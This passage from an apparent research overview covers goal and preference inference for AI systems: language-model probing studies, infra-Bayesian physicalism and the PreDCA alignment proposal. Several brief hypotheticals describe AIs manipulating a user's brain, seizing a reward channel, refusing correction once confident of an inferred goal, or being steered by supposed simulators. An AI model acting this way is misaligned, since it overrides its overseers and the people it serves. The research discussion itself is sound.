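The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. An appeal for effort improved the models' writing, so they had room to do better. Harmful plans by the sponsor made the writing worse, so the models weren't ignoring the plans altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference motivates a language model in other settings. This seems right, though the result doesn't show that the preferences never matter. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

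Fitting the utility function to decisions with consequences may work better than fitting it to stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), language models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and preferences inferred from those choices described their actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games. Models that had shown concern for others and for the environment when asked directly favoured their own payoff more than their answers predicted. The paper's method improves predictions by fitting a model's preferences together with its tendency to make mistakes. But where a good choice depends on what other players will do, a model's false expectations about them could be mistaken for preferences,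 just as the pizza drone's beliefs about the doors could be.

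## Is a utility function a fact about behaviour or about inner workings?

Kosoy's simple version of g, MEG and the *Agents and Devices* formula all score what a program does, so they treat programs with the same policy alike, such as the two versions of the button program. The first version looked up its blue presses in a list, while the second always selected green and had a separate routine that swapped the colours in rounds 7 and 13. Whether the two versions want different things depends on whether a want is a fact about behaviour or about inner workings.

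On a *behavioural* account, a utility function summarises what an agent would do, so two programs with the same policy have the same goals by definition. On a *structural* account, a goal is something inside the agent that produces the behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) takes the structural view, on which having a goal such as running the Boston marathon means having a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. Such goals can combine, so someone who wants to run the marathon and avoid injury still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. A giant table of the runner's movements could reproduce the original training, but it would contain nothing that could combine with a new goal.

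If the structural account is right, reading the code might settle what behaviour leaves open.

### Thoughts that count as behaviour

Kosoy argues that the score given by her physical version of g is not purely behavioural, even though the agent's source code seems to be an input mainly to locate the agent in the universe. In her theory, an agent can send calculations to an external computer, which she calls the envelope, and read the results. The agent's policy covers these exchanges as well as its effects on the rest of the world, so in a sense the policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

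Suppose that in each round the second button program queries an outside computer for the colour to press. The computer returns "green" every time, and the program reverses that answer in rounds 7 and 13. The first program makes no queries. The two programs press the same buttons, but their policies now differ because a query is an action. If an observer instead sends the false answer "blue" in round 8, the second program presses blue and the first still presses green.

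Kosoy adds that the calculations have to physically happen. If someone feeds the program made-up answers from a computer that never ran, the program's code is running but the agent isn't present. To apply this test, an observer has to specify which calculation each exchange with the computer represents. Kosoy suggests that the score may need to penalise complicated specifications, presumably because an observer could otherwise find elaborate reasoning in almost any stream of signals.

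This brings the agent's thoughts into the policy, but they have little effect on g. As long as the computer works, the two programs make the same presses, so any utility function that depends only on presses gives them the same g. Knowing about the exchanges doesn't explain rounds 7 and 13 either. The program might have a fault that reverses good answers, or it might be correcting a computer that gives bad answers in those two rounds. If the second program did the same calculation in its own code, it would again have the same policy as the first, so whether the two programs differ by this measure depends on where we draw the line between program and computer.

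### The same code with different goals

Two agents with identical source code can also work towards different outcomes. Suppose a program's goal is to gain resources, and two copies of it run in a world that contains 10 units. In outcome A, the first copy ends up with 7 units and the second with 3. In outcome B, the amounts are reversed. The first copy works towards A and the second towards B. If a utility function gives one number to each state of the world, the copies have different utility functions, and nobody could discover this by comparing their code.

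The explanation is that the code refers to "me". The instruction "maximise the resources I control" doesn't give any number to a state of the world until someone specifies who "I" is. The copies share a single function with two inputs, u(w, i), which is the amount that agent i controls in world w:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| u(w, first copy) | 7 | 3 |
| u(w, second copy) | 3 | 7 |

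Each row is a utility function in the usual sense. The same thing happens with two copies of a program that learns from rewards, since each copy maximises its own reward signal and the two signals are physically distinct.

This answer seems right, and it matters for an AI that wants to help. If the AI copied the goal out of the first program and ran it unchanged, i would refer to the AI, and it would gather resources for itself. To help, it has to keep i fixed as the first copy, so it needs to know where the program is running as well as what the code is.

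Kosoy's score includes the source code partly so that goals can refer to the agent, but here both copies have the same code. If "me" means every program with this code, the copies hold 10 units between them in either outcome, and neither gains by taking from the other. To represent their rivalry, the goal would have to distinguish one copy by something other than its code, such as what it has observed.

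### Which part of the code is the preference?

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge an observer might have about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes labels for the parts of the algorithm, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Complete knowledge at one level doesn't give the observer the next. Preferring simple explanations works very well for inferring an algorithm from a policy, but Armstrong argues that it fails for inferring the labels.

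Suppose someone opens the pizza drone's code and finds that every variable name is a random string. The code contains two lists, (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 1), each with one number for the front door and one for the back. For each door, the drone multiplies the two numbers, and it flies to the door with the higher product. If the first list holds the probabilities, the drone thinks the customer is probably at the front and values delivery at either door equally. If the second list holds the probabilities, as equal weights, the drone thinks the doors are equally likely and prefers to deliver at the front. The code runs the same way under either labelling.

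An extra assumption can settle this case. Armstrong suggests that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs in response to new evidence. When the drone sees the light at the back door, which is six times as likely if the customer is there, the first list changes to about (0.33, 0.67) and the second stays at (1, 1), so on this assumption the first list must be the beliefs.

With one assumption, reading the code distinguishes two drones that no behavioural test could tell apart. The rival drone, which starts with equal probabilities for the doors, makes the same choices as the first drone both before and after the light. But in the rival's code, the list that changes goes from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.14, 0.86), and the list that stays fixed is (1.5, 0.5).

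The assumption isn't always true, though. A woman who tries olives and never orders them again might have learned how they taste, or eating them might have made her stop liking a taste she used to like.

Labelling the parts of a program also requires deciding where each part begins and ends. In the second version of the button program, an observer could label the selector as the preference and the swap routine as a fault, which means the program wants green. Or the observer could count both routines as the preference, which means it wants blue in rounds 7 and 13. Armstrong gives a more extreme example in which the belief and preference modules are reduced to wires that pass information along, and the action selector is the rest of the agent. This is the structural version of the planner that ignores reward, and it is slightly simpler than the sensible division because there are no boundaries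 between large modules to describe.

One reader objected that a sensible division usually makes a description shorter. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, a description of what they want needs to change only in which goal each team attacks, while a description of their movements needs to change almost entirely. Armstrong replied that the division giving the shortest description is probably not the one that separates preferences from everything else, although he granted that it might be, and that researchers should find out. The hockey example shows that aims can be worth including in a description, but it doesn't help with small deviations such as the one in round 7, which take about the same number of bits under any label.

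The code might not contain a preference module. An observer might have to calculate a preference from many parts of the program, none of which holds it. The observer might also mistake the agent's model of someone else's preferences for the agent's own. For example, someone who imagines how a friend will react to a present is running a rough model of that friend, including the friend's likes and dislikes. An observer who found those likes and dislikes in the person's brain would need a reason not to count them as the person's own.

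Armstrong thinks that access to the brain would still make the task easier. Researchers could label one area as a centre of pleasure and another as part of memory. They would probably need less labelled information than with behaviour alone, but they would need some.

### Would an outsider see the same preferences?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. On his account, people agree about what others want because they share the same evolved machinery for empathy. That machinery makes "Thor is angry" feel like a natural explanation of thunder, although an angry god is far more complicated than electromagnetism. A superintelligent AI without it could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says the AI "would not be wrong."

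A reader, Veedrac, answered with an analogy to temperature. A scientist can choose a scale that gives hotter things higher numbers or one that gives them lower numbers, and the two are about equally simple. An AI that maximised the number might therefore freeze everything, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Likewise, someone's preferences may be objective even though many models of them exist. Veedrac thought that people objectively like things, because it is a fact that they are in one emotional state and not another. Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in people. He thought it was enough for people to have preferences subjectively, provided that someone can give the AI the human way of attributing them.

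The theorem about planners and rewards shows only that a policy and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to identify an agent's preferences. Veedrac is right that it doesn't show there is no fact to find. In the temperature analogy, physicists can tell which end of the scale is hot because heat flows from hot things to cold ones, whatever numbers anyone assigns. Preferences would need a similar test. Veedrac suggests feeling, which might work for people if an AI could tell which brain states feel good, but doesn't help with the button program, which presumably feels nothing.

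### Looking inside language models

Researchers can now test some of this on language models, because they can record a model's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it runs. Arghal and colleagues did so in their navigation study with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model could see each whole grid. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to how well the model did, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to quirks of particular grids.

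They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the activations what was in each square. It was right about 70% of the time. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their real positions on average. The researchers treated the decoded map as the model's beliefs and worked out the best moves on it. A move that was a mistake on the real grid might be sensible on the map.

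| | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were best on the real grid | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Moves that were best on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistakes on the decoded map that were best on the real grid | 86.6% | 61.1% |

On average across all grid sizes, the map accounted for 57.9% of the model's mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures came from an imprecise map of the grid rather than from a lack of preference for reaching the goal. Observers couldn't tell these two causes apart from behaviour alone.

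The last row weakens that conclusion. On the largest grids, about 13% of all moves were best only on the decoded map and another 13% were best only on the real grid, so the map explained the model's moves no better than the real grid did. On small grids, it explained them worse. Some of the mistakes the map seems to explain may be coincidences, since two of the four moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal. The model's beliefs might also be more accurate than the map the probe decoded from them.

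The results also depend on when the model is probed. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the probes read by replacing some of its activations with those from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing them in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer at once always changed it. But replacing every layer's record of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't reveal where the model stores its beliefs or its goal. The researchers also already knew the goal, because they had told the model which square to reach.

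Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues had more success with interventions in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026). They gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked for attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text, whose outputs carried the next task. They selected 122 heads. Copying these heads' outputs into a run in another programming language made the model start the original task in the new language.

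The researchers could read a description of the next task from these heads before the model began it. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the task began, the description was right more than 90% of the time, although another language model judged this and gave credit for partial matches. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs from that point into a different programming language, the model did the same task about 87% of the time. In another experiment, they made a larger set of 250 heads read the stored description of a different task, and the model did that task instead about 94% of the time.

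Whether this counts as having a goal depends on the definition. Sen Sharma and colleagues find that the model doesn't hold a single state until it finishes a task. It seems to repeatedly reread the instructions and compare them with the code written so far to determine what remains. The model therefore has no goal if a goal must be a single state that persists, as in some theories of intention, but it does have one if a goal only has to be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held.

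These are impressive results about what a model is about to do. But an observer who found "blue" encoded inside the button program before round 7 could predict the press without knowing whether the program preferred it. In the version with the swap routine, the observer would find "green" at one stage and "blue" at the next.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can give an objective measure of whether something has a goal. Several of their examples adapt the mouse in a maze that MacDermott and colleagues used to explain MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route reaches it equally well.

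The formal measures handle these cases fairly well. If no choice affects the utility, MEG and Kosoy's g are both 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge for MEG when the cheese is missing. Zero is a sensible score for behaviour that gives no evidence of a goal, and an observer who has the mouse's program can look for evidence by running it in a maze with cheese.

A more serious objection is that goals come at every level of detail. The mouse might want any cheese, or this piece, or cheese now but not later, or only to stop being hungry. Suppose a quarter of baseline policies reach some cheese and an eighth reach the cheddar. A mouse that reaches the cheddar then has a g of 2 bits for wanting cheese and 3 bits for wanting cheddar. Kosoy's rule selects the general goal only if specifying cheddar takes more than one bit beyond specifying cheese, and the number of extra bits depends on the programming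 language. The observer could offer the mouse some brie to test whether it wants cheddar in particular, but endlessly many other distinctions would remain.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its answer depends on what it thinks the first mouse expects. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out, but this practical problem doesn't show that the measure isn't objective. Nobody can compute description complexity in general either, yet it has a definite value once the programming language is fixed.

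They object to looking inside, first, because different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. In the coding model, for example, disabling the 122 heads had little effect, apparently because other heads took over, while disabling 250 made the model much worse. They also object that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese at all. Similarly, the code of the two copies that wanted resources didn't by itself determine whose resources each one wanted.

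Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment seems too weak to support that. Anyone with the weights could run each network on a few examples and see which task it performs, so the weights do contain the information, even though the classifier couldn't extract it.

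Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. Their main claim, that a score describes the fit between a system and someone's model of it, is correct for every measure so far. MEG depends on which features of the world the utility function can take as inputs, and g depends on a prior and a baseline. Once an observer has fixed these, though, the score is as definite as the result of any other calculation.

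An AI has to choose whether to call the button program's swap routine a fault or a taste before it can decide which button to cover in round 7. Many measurements also depend on a choice. For example, a car's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its passengers. But physicists can convert one speed into the other, and they predict the same crash from either one. There is no such conversion between the two descriptions of the swap routine.

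## How would an AI find the right program in the physical world?

Every method so far starts with an agent that somebody has already picked out. But an AI that is supposed to help a person has only its sensors and a theory of physics, which describes particles and fields but doesn't specify which of them make up a person.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism includes a test for whether a world is running a given program. In PreDCA, the alignment proposal Kosoy built on it in 2022, the AI uses that test to look for the person.

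Many theories of ideal agents, including AIXI, avoid the problem by describing the world as a stream of the agent's own observations. Physicists' equations describe fields instead, so predicting the pixels on a drone's camera also requires *bridge rules*, which translate between fields and pixels. These rules are long and messy, so the hypothesis that is simplest in terms of the agent's observations may not be the simplest in terms of physics.

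*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a towel over a camera. To an agent that thinks in pixels, everything going black is a very simple event, so a theory in which the laws of physics change whenever that happens is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. The agent therefore has to take that theory seriously.

Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses describe the world from nobody's point of view. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states. It also covers what every program would output, and how the physical world depends on those outputs. For example, when a calculator works out a sum, the number on its screen depends on the output of the program for that sum.

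An agent with such a hypothesis finds itself by looking for its own source code. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent translates "I see a red room" into "the universe is running my program with a red room as input". The agent can look for anyone else's program the same way.

### When does the world run a program?

Suppose a program outputs either "green" or "blue", and the AI doesn't know which. The AI imagines what the physical world would be like if the output were green, then if it were blue. If the two worlds look the same, the AI has no reason to think the program is running. If no physical state is possible under both outputs, the program is definitely running.

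In between, the answer is a matter of probability. Suppose there is a lamp that might depend on the program:

| | Chance that the lamp is green | Chance that the lamp is blue |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs green | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs blue | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The *total variation distance* d between two probability distributions is half the sum of the differences between them, which here is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that

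Pr[the program is not running] ≤ 1 − d,

so the chance that this program isn't running is at most 0.4.

The 0.4 comes from splitting the lamp's behaviour into two parts. With probability 0.4, the lamp ignores the program and comes on green three times out of four. With probability 0.6, it shows the program's output. Together these give the numbers in the table. The part that ignores the program can't be any larger, because it adds the same probabilities to both rows and so can't exceed the smaller entry for either colour, which is 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue.

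The *bridge transform* extends this to any number of programs. It takes a hypothesis about physics and program outputs, and works out which facts about the outputs the physical world reflects. Kosoy and Appel apply it to each hypothesis separately, because each has its own set of physical states, so they can't be mixed beforehand. Even when two hypotheses share physical states, mixing them first can make a running program undetectable. Suppose the AI gives equal probability to a lamp that shows the program's output and a lamp that shows the opposite colour. The program is running in either case, but in the mixture the lamp is green half the time whatever the output, so d is 0 and the program seems not to be running.

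The test works only if the AI's hypothesis leaves the program's output open. Kosoy said in a discussion of the article that if someone asks whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. To keep the output open, the theory uses *Knightian uncertainty*, which means keeping a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each one is. The AI can then imagine an output of green by keeping only the distributions that rule out blue. Giving each output an ordinary probability wouldn't be enough, because nearly every program would then always count as running under the transform.

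This makes the result depend on what the AI knows. If a hypothesis includes some fact about a program's output, that fact counts as physically present. Kosoy and Appel suggest this may be less subjective than it sounds, because an AI that learns the fact is part of the physical world, which then contains a record of the fact. But an AI that looks for people has to agree with them about who is there, and Kosoy and Appel leave open whether it would.

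An AI also can't use the transform to find out how the world depends on programs. The hypothesis must already specify this dependence, so the AI has to learn it from evidence, starting from a prior that allows any dependence or none.

It also doesn't identify which source code is running when several programs have the same outputs. Kosoy accepts this. In her view, a program known to be functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human. An AI that found the button program in the world would therefore find both versions of it, the one with the list and the one with the swap routine. Anyone who wanted to use the code to decide whether the blue presses are mistakes would need another way to identify which version is running.

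### Why utility functions refer to computations

Each hypothesis can have its own set of physical states, so a utility function over physical states would need a separate translation for every hypothesis. Someone who wants paperclips would need one rule for finding paperclips among atoms and another for finding them among quantum fields. These are bridge rules, and they bring back the towel problem. A theory in which a constant of nature doubles once all paperclips are red would be only slightly more complex than ordinary physics.

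Kosoy and Appel define utility functions over computations instead. The utility depends on which programs the world runs and what they output, and both mean the same thing under every hypothesis. A selfish agent can care about the inputs its program receives, such as the feeling of a warm bath. An altruistic agent can care about other people's programs, or about a program that represents a whole society.

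This is meant to help with goals that someone states in terms of an outdated picture of the world. Suppose a man wants as much diamond as possible and defines diamond in terms of classical physics. Kosoy and Appel would take a program that simulates classical physics and count a history full of diamond as real if the world runs the computations that simulate that history. If the man then learns that the world consists of quantum fields, he can keep his definition and ask whether such a world still runs those classical computations.

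An AI may not find the right program. Classical physics is only approximately true, and the article doesn't show how closely an old theory has to match a new one for the bridge transform to find it there. If someone's goal depends on a badly mistaken theory, the transform might find nothing for the goal to refer to. Kosoy and Appel also don't know what to do when the old theory involves chance.

Another consequence is that a simulation of something is as good as the thing itself. Kosoy told Filan that her theory can't distinguish a quantum world that contains a simulated classical world from a classical world that contains a simulated quantum one. She thinks some people will find this liberating, because it removes any puzzle about whether we are "really" in a simulation. But it could be a problem for someone who uses an AI to feed customers. If simulating a customer's dinner takes fewer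 resources than delivering a pizza, and the simulation is detailed enough to run the same computations, the AI has no reason to prefer delivering the pizza.

### The monotonicity principle

The bound on the lamp's program limits only the chance that the program is *not* running. The program might be running even when the lamp's behavior doesn't appear to depend on it. A more detailed description of the world might show that the lamp's flicker depends on the program, or that something smaller than any known particle does. The AI can never rule out such a description, so it can never be certain that a program isn't running.

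Kosoy and Appel's agents also judge each choice by the worst case their uncertainty allows. Together, these two features make it useless for the agents to want a program not to run.

Suppose running Alice's program, which is having a good day, is worth 3, and running Bob's, which is in agony, is worth −5. An AI that runs Alice's program is sure of the 3. If it also runs Bob's, the total is −2. If it doesn't, Bob's program may still be running in some physical detail the AI hasn't detected, so the worst-case total is also −2. An AI that judges by the worst case therefore has no reason to leave Bob's program off.

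The resulting rule, called the *monotonicity principle*, is that utility can never fall when the world runs more programs, provided the programs' outputs stay the same. In an example from Kosoy, an agent cares only about the experiences of a red room and a green room. Having both must be at least as good as having one, and having one at least as good as having neither. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. For an agent that cares about the world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding another world, however bad, never makes things worse.

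But most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. No utility function in the theory represents that preference, so an AI using this method would infer the wrong utility function for anyone who has it, however good its evidence was.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers four responses, roughly from the most plausible to the least:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists.
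- Something is wrong with the theory. Kosoy and Appel can remove the principle by keeping only the cases in which as few programs as possible run, but then a more detailed description of the world no longer gives a more informative answer.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so an agent that seems to prefer death to torture may simply believe in some chance of an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept its odd consequences.

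Kosoy and Appel also argue that an AI with a monotone version of its user's utility function would probably do little harm. It might choose a terrible future over the destruction of everything, but it would face only those two options if something had already gone very wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but Kosoy and Appel think it would usually have no incentive to.

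That seems too optimistic. An AI might run detailed simulations of people to predict how real people will behave, and it would give no weight to any suffering in them. In a review of the article a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet."

### How PreDCA finds the user

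PreDCA stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The AI goes through these three steps for every hypothesis about the world that it takes seriously.

In *precursor detection*, the AI calculates g for each program in the hypothesis to see whether that program is an agent. An agent is a *precursor* if it could have followed a policy that prevented the AI's code from ever running. The engineer who switched the AI on is a precursor, because she could have left it off. Her cat is also a precursor, if it counts as an agent, because it could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens may also be precursors, if they could have invaded before anyone built the AI.

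*Classification* narrows these down. In Kosoy's original outline, the AI classifies each precursor as benign (humans), malign, or irrelevant (such as animals and earlier AIs). It discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

Kosoy then suggested a way to identify the AI's user among its precursors, the humans who might have prevented it. The AI imagines taking random actions at some moment and works out how much information about them reaches each agent's observations. It then does the same for information passing from the agent's actions to the AI's sensors. The user should be the precursor for whom this round trip is quickest.

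Suppose the AI prints ten random bits on a screen. The engineer at the desk reads all ten and can type a reply within seconds. A colleague who hears about the message by phone might need an hour to reply. An alien four light years away can't reply in less than eight years. The engineer has by far the tightest connection to the AI, and the AI can work this out without knowing what an engineer is.

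In the *assistance* step, the AI infers the user's utility function using the rule from Kosoy's talk, which favours simple utility functions on which the program scores well. The AI then acts on the function it inferred. If it serves several people, it combines their functions.

### Why the user comes from before the AI

An AI that tries to satisfy whatever a person wants at the time has an incentive to change what the person wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, an AI alters a man's brain so that he wants only to tap his knee, because that want is easy to satisfy.

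Kosoy's definition of a precursor prevents this. Once the AI exists, nobody can stop it from having existed, so an altered man isn't a precursor, and the AI takes its instructions from the man as he was before. The AI also can't create a new, easily pleased agent and make that agent the user. Nor does it have a reward button to seize, because it learns about the user from how the world works, not through a special channel.

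Fixing the moment solves only part of the problem, because a program's policy covers every input it could receive, including lies, threats and clever arguments. Brain surgery replaces the man's program, so the AI can ignore what he wants afterwards, but persuasion gives the same program new inputs. The AI could still conclude that the original man's utility function highly values knee-tapping in any history where someone has talked him into it. Ruling that out requires a normative assumption about manipulation, as before.

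### Gaps in the definition and the missing classifier

One of Kosoy's three main concerns about her own proposal was that the definition of a precursor might have serious holes, and she had already found one.

Suppose a hypothesis includes as a fact that the engineer switches the AI on at nine o'clock. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI has to imagine that she doesn't switch it on. In the theory, imagining something means keeping only the possibilities in which it happens, and this hypothesis contains none in which she leaves the AI off. The definition therefore fails to detect the most obvious precursor. This puzzled a reader, since it seems clear that the AI wouldn't have run if she had acted differently. Kosoy replied that this kind of imagining makes sense only for things about which the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty. An agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its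 own future actions, but not about everything else.

Kosoy proposes fixing this by looking at vaguer versions of the hypothesis that aren't much harder to describe. One might specify only that the AI runs if the engineer switches it on, and leave open whether she does. The AI can then imagine either choice. Kosoy later found an approach she considered more elegant, which applies the bridge transform twice. The first pass finds which programs are running, and the second finds which programs affect whether other programs run. She wasn't sure which of two versions of this approach was correct.

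Her second concern was that nobody had a classifier good enough to tell humans from everything else. She suggested using a very rough model of the human brain, what people know about other AIs, the computing resources each agent needs, and g. But she had no concrete plan and said the work needed knowledge from outside computer science.

Kosoy has since said that a model of human cognition is no longer needed. Under her revised rule, any agent whose loop with the AI is quicker than some threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user.

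The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a laboratory runs monitoring software that can block the AI from starting and that reads its output in milliseconds. If the software's g is high enough to make it an agent, it is a precursor with a much tighter loop than any human. The AI would then find two users in the true hypothesis and discard that hypothesis, or, if the threshold is strict enough, find only the software.

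Her third concern was that the AI wouldn't defer to anyone once it was confident it had found the right user. It would accept correction only as far as doing so served the inferred utility function. If it had mistaken the button program's slips for wants, it would keep covering the green button in round 7 while the owner objected.

### Soto's critique

Soto, another alignment researcher, wrote a short critique that questions whether the bridge transform finds running programs. For example, two programs might examine the same set of mathematical axioms, one searching for a contradiction and the other for a proof that there isn't one. If exactly one of them can succeed, the result of either reveals the result of the other. Now suppose a computer runs only the contradiction search. If the proof search had a different result, the contradiction search would too, and the computer's screen would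 look different, so the transform identifies both programs as running. Soto concluded that the transform instead detects which outputs the world contains information about.

In a later exchange, Soto argued the point further with an example of two programs. The first searches for a mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, which would prove that the axioms contain no contradiction. The second simulates a room in which a computer looks for a contradiction in the axioms and gives a person an electric shock if it finds one. The second program outputs whether the person screamed. If one of the two searches is sure to succeed, the programs' outputs are always opposite. Anyone who knows one output can then work out the other, so running the first program might seem to create a person who suffers.

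Kosoy answered that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, such as everything the person thinks and does before the shock. A plain search contains no information about those, so the transform doesn't show that they are running. Soto accepted this, and it does seem to answer the case of a whole person, because people are complicated. For something as simple as the button program, a few bits elsewhere in the world could make it appear to be running there.

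Soto also objected that PreDCA builds in a particular view of computation. For instance, the theory doesn't distinguish one running copy of a program from several. Kosoy defends this by asking when one computer becomes two. Two servers in different rooms look like they run two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on a single machine that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She concludes that a program either runs or doesn't, and that there is no fact about how many times. Soto replied that even if she is right, many users care about how many people are happy or in pain, and an AI with this theory can't represent what they care about.

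Another worry was that PreDCA would lock in the values of whoever happened to be the user. Kosoy didn't consider this a real problem, because if people want humanity to keep developing morally, that wish is part of their present utility function and the AI will act on it. This reply depends on the inference finding the wish. The inference could miss it, because Kosoy's rule penalises complexity and an open-ended hope for wiser values may be harder to describe than most wants.

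### What if the AI thinks someone is simulating it?

An AI can also find the wrong user because it is wrong about where it is. Bridge rules make this worse. If an AI needs a long rule to pick out its own computer from the rest of the universe, being simulated by somebody in a simpler universe may look like a shorter explanation. If that explanation is 100 bits shorter, the AI considers the simulation 2^100 times as likely. The supposed simulators could then influence what the AI does, whether or not they exist. In PreDCA, they would also be precursors, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation.

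Kosoy offers three defences. First, her theory needs no bridge rules, so a simulation no longer gets this enormous advantage. Second, the original classifier would discard hypotheses with malign precursors. Third, the revised rule favours the human user, because any simulation that the AI can't detect has to include the user reading the AI's output and responding to it.

Soto asked whether simulators could make tiny changes that slowed the loop between the AI and the user. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave the user inside the threshold. She was more concerned about a simulation containing a version of the user too rough to count as an agent. The theory might then need a definition of a rough agent, although she thought it possible that any such version would turn out to be an agent with nearly the same goals as the user.

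She also conjectures that a theorem about agreement would remove the problem. If a user and an AI live in the same world, see what the other sees and start from similar priors, they should reach compatible beliefs. The AI would then believe it was in a simulation only if the user ought to believe it too. But the theorem might also have to assume that the user and the AI have similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular, because PreDCA is supposed to produce that similarity.

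Soto doubted that any human-made procedure could remove every dangerous hypothesis from such a vast collection. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where a protocol can be proved secure against an enormous range of attacks. A large number of attacks therefore doesn't make defence impossible, but there may be no such proof for this task. Kosoy described her own arguments as informal and hoped to turn them into a theorem.

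### Looking for the operator in a learned world model

A team of young researchers tried to adapt the idea to AI systems that someone might actually build. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) assumes a system like EfficientZero, an AI that learns a model of its environment and searches for good actions within it, but with a much larger model and a better search. The proposal then has four parts:

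1. A neural network learns a world model by predicting future observations.
2. An "Agentometer" looks through the world model for agents, and a recognition program estimates which policy the human operator follows.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns that policy into probabilities for the operator's utility function, using a version of Kosoy's rule.
4. A search program looks for actions that lead to outcomes with high utility.

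Here the utility function depends on the world model's internal states instead of on computations. That avoids the monotonicity principle, but it ties the goal to whatever concepts the network learns. The researchers acknowledge that these may be very different from human concepts, and that a preference for simplicity could then lead to strange utility functions.

The researchers expected the Utiliscope to handle human irrationality well, because a lower g should explain mistakes better than adding exceptions to the utility function. The button program shows that this isn't reliable, since an exception can raise g by about as much as it adds to the description, and by more if the mistakes follow a pattern. They did suspect that complexity and g shouldn't have equal weight, and proposed finding the right balance by testing the method on simple agents with known goals.

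The researchers implemented a small example with short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments, in which the agent was separate from its environment. The example left out the hard part of calculating g for the operator, which is finding the operator's policy inside the neural network and replacing it with other policies. They wrote that it was unclear "even in principle" how to identify all the programs in a network. They suggested searching through parts of the network or pairs of regions in its activations, but didn't know whether either would work.

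One commenter asked why anyone who could do all this would still need the formula. If a tool can extract a person's policy from a network, it could presumably extract the person's preferences too. The reply was that g measures how well something achieves goals, so it should help identify an agent even if the network represents people in a form no human would recognise. The extraction tool could then be fairly crude, because ranking a long list of candidates by g would identify the best ones. This is a reasonable approach, but the right candidate still has to be on the list. Ranking by g alone also wouldn't single out the operator, since a chess program or even a thermometer might score higher with a simple goal than a person does.

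By the end of the project, the researchers had become less confident. One now thought the main problem was that the learned parts of the system might develop goals of their own. He also said that he understood why Kosoy and Appel wanted a bridge transform after seeing how hard it was to find programs in the network. Another had come to doubt that this kind of design would lead to very capable AI, and expected it to come instead from a single network that learned its own search process. The third thought that the definitions needed many more experimental tests.

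### Proofs, tests and progress by 2026

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* proposes testing the definition of g as the first step towards understanding PreDCA well enough to simplify it and to find and fix any flaws.

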